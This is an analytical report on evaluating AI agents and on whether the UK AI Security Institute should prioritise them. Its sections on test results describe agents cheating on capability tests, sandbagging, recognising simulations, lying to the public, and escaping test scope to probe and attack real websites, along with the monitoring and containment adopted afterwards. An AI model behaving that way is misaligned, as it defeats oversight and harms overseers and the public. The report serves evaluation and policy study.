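Apart from these crimes, most of the agent use that researchers have recorded is medium-stakes software work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the requests in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, and no other field made up more than a few percent. But agents are gaining more permissions, and there are more and more tools for moving money and doing other consequential work.

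People also seem to give agents less independence than the models' abilities would allow. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, 999 in 1,000 stretches of Claude Code's work lasted less than about 42 minutes. The figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is human working time and Anthropic's is the agent's own. Anthropic still sees a gap between what agents can finish and what people let them do, although finishing a task is different from finishing it safely, as the July incidents showed. If the gap is real, agents could quickly become more autonomous without any new model, because users would only have to change their settings.

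Experience with software may be a poor guide to how agents will be used in other fields. A programmer can run an agent's code and see whether it works, which makes it relatively safe to approve actions automatically and check the result. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic says this could slow the growth of trust in those fields, but considers it an open question whether they will adopt agents as software engineering did. If people in those fields also approve actions automatically and check only the result, they will catch fewer mistakes than programmers do.

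Researchers may also find it harder to observe the change. A cryptocurrency tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use the same browser to book a flight or empty a bank account. Stein expects researchers to learn less from catalogues of tools as general-purpose tools spread, and expects the catalogues to stop being useful if agents begin building their own tools as needed. AI already helps to write many public tools. The share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

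## How far test results can be trusted

A tester can mark a chatbot's answer to a factual question against a list of correct answers. An agent's work is harder to mark because most tasks can be done in many acceptable ways, and checking only the final result can miss a bad step, such as buying the wrong ticket before the right one. A model also picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can diverge early and end differently.

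The score also depends on things other than the model, including the scaffold, the tools and the limit on time or tokens. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test. If the instructions don't say where to save a file, but the scoring program looks in only one folder, the test measures how well the agent guesses the folder.

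Success on a test shows the minimum an agent can do, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cautions that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

The international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a joint exercise to find out where such problems arise. AISI announced it in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the network cared more about the methods than the scores. They do not name the models, which are now well behind the best.

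Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks came from a malicious user, who might ask the agent to find a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless but the material contained an attacker's hidden instruction. A third group had no attacker but included a trap, such as a password in one of a file of tweets to post. Two agents each attempted the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tools were simulated, and each agent tried each task once. People then read the record of every run and marked it pass or fail.

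The agent built on a larger, closed model passed 46% of the time on average, and the one built on a smaller, open model 23%. Neither the type of risk nor the language made a consistent difference. A "fail" did not always mean that the agent had done harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the third group, if it could not get the tools to work. These tool failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each kind of task separately, much as CAISI does for hijacking.

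### AI models as judges

People take a long time to read long records, so testers often have another AI model do the marking. The exercise compared two such judges with people. The judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded that it had refused outright.

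Errors that are mostly in the same direction do not cancel out. Suppose a model acting as judge disagrees with people on 20% of tasks and is always the more lenient. An agent that people pass 46% of the time will then appear to pass 66% of the time, and adding more tasks will not correct the figure. Several results described earlier depend on models as judges, including Anthropic's estimate of how often a person is involved in the work of its customers' agents.

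The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues advise testers to settle such cases before the test begins. They also advise trying out the judge's instructions beforehand, because their own first version described only ways to fail, and the judge sometimes flagged successful runs as failures.

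### Why agents failed at hacking tasks

AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two open-weight models 79 capture-the-flag exercises from one public collection and 40 much harder ones from another, with ten runs at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of exercises affected the results far more than any setting. The better model solved about two-thirds of the easier collection and a tenth of the harder one. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of the agent's tools, partly because the agents found simple workarounds. More randomness in word choice made one model perform worse and had little effect on the other.

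Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. One model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder exercises, but according to the records it was often repeating a plan that had already failed. The limit matters more for newer models, which were still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's 2026 tests. Testers can therefore underestimate a new generation of models if they keep a token limit that was generous for the previous one.

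The records also exposed faults in the tests. One exercise gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 runs to fail. In another, which both agents failed every time, the test computer could not fetch a file that a person could open in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. Better agents would probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still understate what these two agents could do.

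Faulty tasks can also affect how agents behave, as the mistaken prompts did in the July 2026 tests. AISI has since added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Small samples

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in 3 of 10 runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs, the interval goes from the lower to the upper value of

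(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The two versions' intervals overlap heavily, so these results alone do not establish that the newer one was better. The stronger evidence is that it completed Cooling Tower, which the older version never did. The first row matters for safety claims because an agent that fails ten times in a row could still succeed in a quarter of future runs.

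More runs would help, but they are expensive. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 runs. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, that would cost about $137,000 and take more than a year and a half if the runs were done one at a time.

Testers can also reduce uncertainty by using more tasks. In the joint exercise, each model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about half of the 79 easier tasks, so a single run at any one of those tasks would have shown little. Much of this random variation averaged out across the whole set, and going from five runs per task to ten barely reduced the uncertainty. A cyber range is one long task, so testers can only average over repeated runs of it.

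The formula assumes that runs are independent and accounts only for luck. It cannot correct for a faulty prompt or a lenient judge.

### Cheating

An agent cheats on a test when it gets credit in a way the testers meant to rule out, such as by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

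An invented example shows how the gap gets so wide. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. It solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Rearranging METR's fitted curve gives the 50% time horizon as h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/k), where t is the task length (16 hours), p is the success rate, and a smaller k means success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer.

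| Runs with cheating count as | Success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 37 hours | 87 hours |

The same 20 runs give horizons that differ by a factor of 5 with the steeper curve and by a factor of 30 with the flatter one. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24.

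When an agent cheats on a test, counting the run as a failure understates its ability if it could also have done the task properly, but counting it as a success credits it with work it never did. The choice is harder in hacking tests, because finding a way in that nobody intended is much of what an attacker does. Testers can at least publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did.

### Agents that notice they are in a test

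In the joint exercise, one agent complied with a request to apply for a US Social Security number for an invented person, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues found signs that the agent knew it was in a simulation in at least two of the larger model's English runs and five of the smaller model's, or between 1% and 3% of the tasks. These counts exclude any runs in which the agent noticed but wrote nothing about it. Some of the imitation tools revealed that they were not real. The GitHub search tool, for example, rejected commands that work on the real site.

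In April 2026, AISI described what an agent had found out about its testers. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In Anthropic's more recent simulated exercise, of October 2026, each time Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. They therefore recognised the simulation in at least roughly 30% of runs, and possibly in many more. The tasks differed too much from those in the joint exercise for a direct comparison, but evaluators can no longer assume that models rarely recognise a test.

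Whether an agent knows it is being tested matters less for capability tests. The agent is told to do its best, and knowing that the task is a test need not make it better or worse at hacking. The exception is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it.

A model that recognises a conduct test can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. It might behave better because it expects somebody to check, so good results may be too reassuring. It might also behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, so bad results may be too alarming. For Mythos 5, researchers could compare its behaviour in simulations with what it had done to real people in July. Most models have no such comparison, and nobody would want to obtain one deliberately.

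### Unrealistic conditions

Testers switch off a developer's safeguards because a filter that stopped the agent halfway would hide what the model can do. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Leaving out defenders also makes an attack look more likely to succeed than it would be against a company with an alert security team, while leaving out a skilled human partner makes the estimate of ability too low.

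These errors do not cancel out, because each matters for a different kind of attacker. The successes of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy best represent an attacker who has an unfiltered model and is already inside the network, with no one watching. For other attackers, the result needs adjusting, and no one has measured by how much.

Tests of refusal have a similar weakness. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model might refuse at first but comply as the user gradually changes the context, which AgentHarm would miss because it uses only one user message.

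### When a test reaches real people

The July incidents showed that testing itself can put the public at risk. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and a later one at Meta, had different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. "You just don't test without monitoring."

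Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, was more sympathetic. He called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

Martin's criticism is fair in AISI's case, where general network monitoring raised the alarm three days after the unsanctioned actions began. It fits OpenAI less well, because staff there had seen the agents' message board weeks before the intrusion and decided they didn't need to stop the run. Monitoring helps only if the people who receive the warning understand it and have the authority to act.

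AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it could resume most of its testing, having made three changes with support from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- Agents get much more restricted access to the internet, and staff have to justify giving them any.
- Monitoring designed for the purpose follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
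- Staff design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could reach.

AISI describes this as the first phase and says work remains. Anthropic made a similar change. It paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. In the United States, the body formerly called CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that one of them is to start or resume a test only if the organisation's senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

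These measures did not end the problem. In October 2026, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. The test examined the agents' alignment, so extra precautions that apply only to tests of hacking ability would not have covered it.

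A fault discovered late also casts doubt on earlier results. According to SC Media's column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the testing company Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario. The column argues that testers should record how they configured each run, so that customers can later find out whether a fault affected their results.

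### Realism against containment

Tighter containment makes a test safer but can make it less informative. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot fetch the tools that a real attacker would use, so its failure is weaker evidence that an attack would fail. The restrictions may also make it easier for the agent to tell that it is being tested. If a monitor blocks an action, the testers learn that the agent tried it but not whether it would have worked. That is often enough for a conduct test, which is concerned with what the agent attempts, but it can leave a capability test without a result.

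AISI accepts that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access as models improved. It now aims to use finer controls on what agents can reach, and to keep its tests as realistic as those controls allow.

Testers can also build a more realistic world inside the container, but this takes time. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in AISI's first round of tests. El Filali and Bedar cite a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, who created a well-known coding benchmark, that a benchmark is already obsolete if the best model scores 80% when it comes out. By that standard, Zero Energy was obsolete from the start as a measure of whether the best models can succeed. AISI can still use it to compare how quickly and cheaply they succeed, and the planned version in which agents start outside the protected systems may be harder.

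## The case for making agents a government institute's priority, and the objections

AISI already studies agents in several of its teams. Making them the priority would mean that work on agents gets first call on new researchers, computing time and requests to developers for access, while something else waits. A case for doing this has to show more than that agents are dangerous. The three factors in AISI's research agenda supply most of the argument:

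1. Agents could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
2. The most advanced AI capabilities make that risk particularly worse.
3. A government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions.
4. Agents meet these conditions more fully than the other risks that compete for the same staff and money.
5. The institute should therefore put agents first.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, which AISI does not state. The first three would justify studying agents, but they could equally justify studying how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

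### Whether agents could do severe harm

The threat to national security is the easier half to support. Frontier agents took over the simulated company in AISI's hardest cyber range, and a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks they could probably do the same to some real British companies. The NCSC has also said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times. The head of MI5 has warned of autonomous AI systems that may evade human control, as a peer reminded the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief.

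Agents have not yet caused severe and widespread harm. AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident in July 2026, and nobody has shown that an agent carried out the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed an open letter about the year's incidents, called them relatively minor, though he thought an attack on important infrastructure could be serious (UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*).

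The lack of a past catastrophe does not refute the premise, which is about what agents could do. But no test has confirmed that agents that succeed against a simulated network without defenders could cause a national emergency.

### Whether better models make the risk worse

The risk of deliberate attacks grows as models become more capable. The length of the hacking tasks they can complete has doubled every few months, and each new generation has solved exercises that the previous one could not.

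In Gray Swan's competitions, a model's capability was a poor guide to how easily attackers could hijack it. The evidence is mixed on whether newer models take more unsanctioned actions. GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor, whereas Anthropic's newer models overstepped less often than Mythos 5, at least in a simulation that they recognised as one. Some harm does not require a frontier model, since an old model with administrator rights can delete a database.

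This premise therefore supports prioritising the risks from capable agents over other problems with agents. It also gives an institute a reason to work on the newest models. Open-weight models trail the best ones by only a few months, so testing today's best model gives some warning of what anyone may soon be able to run without a developer's safeguards.

### What a government body can contribute

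A charity can build a simulated network, but it lacks the intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has partners including the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what it calls the national security community. The Home Office and the police help it work out how criminals might use AI. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to AISI.

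AISI also has no product to sell. A developer that tests its own agent loses money if the result delays a release, and a security company that tests it may sell the fix for the problems it finds. AISI has to justify its budget, which gives it some incentive to find alarming results, but it doesn't gain when one company's model looks safer than another's.

Rival developers have little reason to give each other unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. An outside body can run the same tests on models from several companies, as AISI did when it found similar misconduct in models from more than one developer. That body need not be part of government, though. METR, a non-profit, has spent time inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

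AISI's connection to ministers is harder for others to copy. In August 2025, Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). In April 2026, two ministers warned businesses that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Quinn reports on the technology site DIGIT that the warning drew on AISI's finding that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. Companies could therefore learn of a test result in time to improve their defences.

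Access to ministers does not guarantee that they will act. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it reflected poorly on the current Prime Minister that it took a cyberattack and a formal letter to make him seriously concerned about AI.

AISI's factor, however, is about who can best deliver *solutions*, and many of those depend on the developers who train the models and the businesses that decide what their agents can access. DSIT reported in December 2025 that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way past one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. AISI works with developers on the safeguards, but these times do not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI. The premise is more convincing for measuring risks and giving warning than for fixing the problems found in testing.

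### Why agents rather than another risk

Agency, meaning the ability to act on the world rather than only answer questions, adds to the risk in each of AISI's six domains, though how much it adds varies greatly.

| AISI's domain | What agents add | What would remain if AI only gave answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse | Carrying out the steps of an attack | Advice and code for a human attacker |
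| Criminal Misuse | Contacting many victims and handling transactions | Convincing messages, forged voices and images |
| Autonomous Systems | Nearly all of the risk | Very little |
| Societal Resilience | Agents reacting to one another in markets and services | Effects on jobs, and people relying on bad advice |
| Dual-use Science | Running parts of a research project | Expert advice to a person in a laboratory |
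| Human Influence | Running a long campaign across many accounts | Persuasion in conversation |

The risks of cyber misuse, crime and loss of control all grow as agents do more without help. A single advance, such as a model that keeps track of a long task, can increase all three at once. The institute's methods also apply across these risks, so a team that learns to monitor long runs, or to tell whether an agent has detected that it is being tested, can pass the technique to every other team.

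Biological and chemical misuse has the strongest competing claim to be the institute's priority. The harm could be very large, and much of it does not depend on agents. DSIT says AI systems already outperform researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not once have done. In those cases a person does the work and the AI system gives advice. An institute that prioritised agents by shrinking its biology team would neglect a risk that meets all three of its own factors.

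If agents matter in every domain, as the argument from overlap holds, AISI could also reasonably leave the work spread across its teams, and calling agents a priority would change nothing. The priority makes a practical difference only if the institute funds the shared work separately, or moves people when two domains need the same staff.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's most recent and fullest statement of the danger is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and dated 29 November 2026. It concentrates on the use of agents to build more capable AI. If that process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement, which METR and Anthropic have been trying to measure. The directors wrote that this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

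Inc. Russia gives the most detailed account of AISI's evidence. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September, the agents' work would have cost an outside customer about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

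From there the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Agents will produce more code and run more experiments than people can check.
2. Companies will then have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and a mistake that those systems miss could affect the models that come next.
3. If research also speeds up, there will be less time to measure new abilities and build safeguards against them.
4. Governments may find out late, because companies use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

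Step 4 means that an institute that waited for clear proof could be too late to help. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying Politico, reports AISI's warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that the fear was mistaken, which is one argument for asking developers for regular figures now.

AISI told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

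De Zoete and Burnikell believe that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but they "remain highly uncertain" about this, their main conclusion. Inc. Russia reports several reasons for the doubt. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, and so could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence consists of the developers' own estimates, and Anthropic has not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of new models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a background paper published on 30 November, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

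Similar caution applies to the figures, because they measure how much work agents do, which may not match how much they discover. OpenAI also pays less for its own models than a customer would, so its agent use may cost it much less than the same use would cost a customer. METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence of faster progress, but most of the acceleration it found came from agents assisting researchers.

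The letter helps support the weakest premise in the argument for priority. According to the primer, automated research could bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse. If that is right, agents that do AI research would increase biological risk too, even though a person would still do the laboratory work.

### What Burnham did in response

Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and quoted its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also asked companies to work with the institute on new standards and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

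Some of what the government announced alongside this was not a response to the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. The Budget had already set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions prompted the urgent review of every department's defences.

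The letter therefore got AISI's concern to the top of government within a day, which no laboratory or charity could count on. It is not yet known whether the Cabinet committee will change any decision.

### The objection that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against this kind of priority in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Similarly, a model can improve in months while a hospital takes years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. On this view, test scores rise much faster than the power people give to AI, and society has time to adapt.

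Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a polite email with a link for a customer to open. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harm depends on where the link leads, which the email provider and web browser can check. So they argue that governments should focus on *resilience*, the ability to absorb attacks and recover from them, which protects people whichever model an attacker uses and even if nobody foresaw the attack.

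Records of ordinary use support part of this. Most observed agents do software work, and users let them run for much less time than test results suggest they could. The point about where to put defences also fits the evidence on hijacking, because limiting an agent's permissions protects the user even if an attack fools the model.

But attackers can adopt a new model on the day they get it, without a regulator's approval or a redesigned hospital. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Slow public adoption also could not have prevented the July incidents, because the agents were running inside test programmes, one of them on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The same applies to AISI's concern about research agents, since the companies building AI are adopting it fastest.

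Resilience also requires information about future threats. A council that can afford to fix only some of its old computers would want to know whether cheap agents can now exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to have more technical expertise and to collect evidence about AI. The remaining objection is mostly about proportion. An institute could spend a great deal measuring exactly how well a model attacks a simulated company, and too little helping real companies recover.

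### The objection that people are already being harmed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, argued in *Under the radar?* (2024) that testing a model alone cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe. Their safety depends on who uses them, on whom and for what. An agent that sorts job applications might pass every security test and still reject qualified people because of where they went to school. To find that out, a tester would need the employer's records and the applicants' experience, which a cyber range cannot provide.

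AISI leaves such work to others. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in February 2025, he said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the omission of bias. A small episode in 2026 suggests that AISI can also put off other subjects. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, MPs studying AI's effects on workers complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting they requested in July. The delay may have been only bad administration in a summer when the institute was dealing with its own incident.

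An invented calculation shows why the two sides find it hard to agree. Suppose a catastrophic attack would cost £100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an everyday harm costs £500 million every year, and an institute could reduce either by 1%. Working on the catastrophe would save £1 million a year on average, and working on the everyday harm would save £5 million. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1 in 100, working on it would save £10 million a year, which makes it the better choice. Researchers can count everyday harms such as people being wrongly refused a job, but nobody knows the chance of catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

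The best answer to the objection is a division of labour. Westminster Brief reports that ministers have said Britain's existing regulators will supervise AI in their own fields, informed by AISI's findings. Several of these regulators already enforce laws on discrimination and data protection, and a team of computer security specialists would add little to their judgement about what is fair. This answer works only if those regulators have staff who can examine an agent.

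Prioritising agents also means addressing present harms, because fraud, hijacked assistants and attacks on public services hurt people now. Kyle's examples in 2025 included criminals who used faked video to steal $25 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute's point about method applies especially to agents, since the harm an agent can do depends on its tools, its permissions and the people around it. An institute that took agents seriously would have to study some of them where people use them, as AISI began to do with its catalogue of agents' tools.

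### The objection that some agents should not be built

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, argued against building the most independent kind of agent in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the user gives up, from those where the model has no effect on what the program does next to those where it writes and runs new code on its own. They consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people increase with each step up the scale. They accept that agents can be useful, but think partly autonomous ones offer most of the benefit with less of the danger.

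They also mention a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People caught the error by comparing the report with other warning systems, a step that a fully autonomous system would leave out.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, testing could itself do harm. A government that measures how safely fully autonomous agents behave is already treating their existence as settled. Developers can mention the tests when they release a model, and customers may take that as approval, although AISI does not certify anything. In its July tests, the institute also put capable systems on the open internet with their safeguards off, which is what critics of such agents fear.

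A related demand, for a ban on superintelligent AI, became more prominent in 2026. The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the makers of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them. The article is about superintelligence rather than agents in general, so someone could support the ban and still want agents that write software.

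A ban on agents that act outside human limits would still require testing, because it could be enforced only if somebody could tell which agents do so. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for ways to verify that agents stay within the limits people set. Much of the public evidence for restricting agents also comes from tests, including the finding that Mythos 5 usually carried on with an attack after being told that its target was a real person. Testing an agent can still imply approval of it, but AISI could reduce this problem by stating with each result which dangers it did not test, and by being willing to conclude that a certain kind of agent should not be released. The second step would be difficult because AISI currently offers evidence without policy recommendations.

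### The objection that the institute depends on the companies

An institute without legal powers can test only what companies let it test. If it embarrasses a company, the company can delay giving it the next model or send the model to another tester. The institute may then soften its conclusions without being asked to, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Giving priority to frontier agents makes this problem worse because only a few companies have them, whereas a researcher studying bias in a recruitment product could buy the product.

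Events in autumn 2026 gave this objection considerable support. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report with Burnham in the House of Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). After the Hugging Face intrusion, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The chair also expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chairs a government research agency, had taken a global lobbying job. Government and the AI companies draw on the same small group of experts, so AISI cannot easily avoid such ties.

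About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter in October that called the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient (Infostart, *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*, 2026). Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should not need the laboratories' permission to look inside their systems (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

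AISI's record is better than the objection implies. While it still needed Anthropic's cooperation, it reported that Mythos 5 had lied to members of the public, and it published an unflattering explanation of why. This is evidence of some independence but doesn't guarantee it, because readers can see only what AISI published. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but if it relied on them, it would learn about each new ability several months late.

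The dependence is partly a political choice. As oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. But a British law would not fully solve the problem if the American government told its companies to keep their models in the United States.

### The objection that competition comes first

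President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a leading economic and security aim, and in September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He has called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

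People can hold a more careful version of this position while accepting that the risks are real. If China will build powerful agents whatever America does, American caution only changes who has the best ones. A country that falls behind will have weaker cyber defences and less influence over international rules. Slow adoption also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that agents could have helped to find. Government experts are scarce, and on this view they should study foreign systems and help firms to use AI rather than look for unlikely forms of misbehaviour in their own country's products.

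People who hold this view can still want an institute that tests agents. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with China asked the US institute to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones, citing its technical expertise and testing experience (Lokmat Times' *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat* (2025)). The institute later found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than those built on leading American ones, which matters for both safety and competition.

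Businesses will also be slower to adopt agents they cannot trust. Kyle made this argument about AI in general when he renamed AISI. A hijacked agent inside a ministry could also give a foreign power access that its hackers had failed to get. AISI cannot block releases, so its tests need not delay them. Anthropic, which has strong commercial reasons to hurry, said on 30 November that it would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV.

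These replies are less persuasive to someone who accepts the danger and still prefers speed. Testing itself may not delay a release, but a serious finding creates pressure to delay it, which is a large part of why people want the tests.

### Disagreements about facts and about government

More evidence could narrow some of these disputes. Others would continue even if everyone agreed about how agents behave.

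| Objection | What evidence could help to settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow | How quickly attackers and AI companies adopt agents, compared with everyone else | How much to spend on warning and how much on recovery |
| People are being harmed now | How often agents in use treat people unfairly, and whether regulators can detect it | How to weigh known harms against a small chance of catastrophe |
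| Some agents should not be built | Whether anyone can keep highly autonomous agents within set limits | Whether a government may forbid a useful product because of what it might do |
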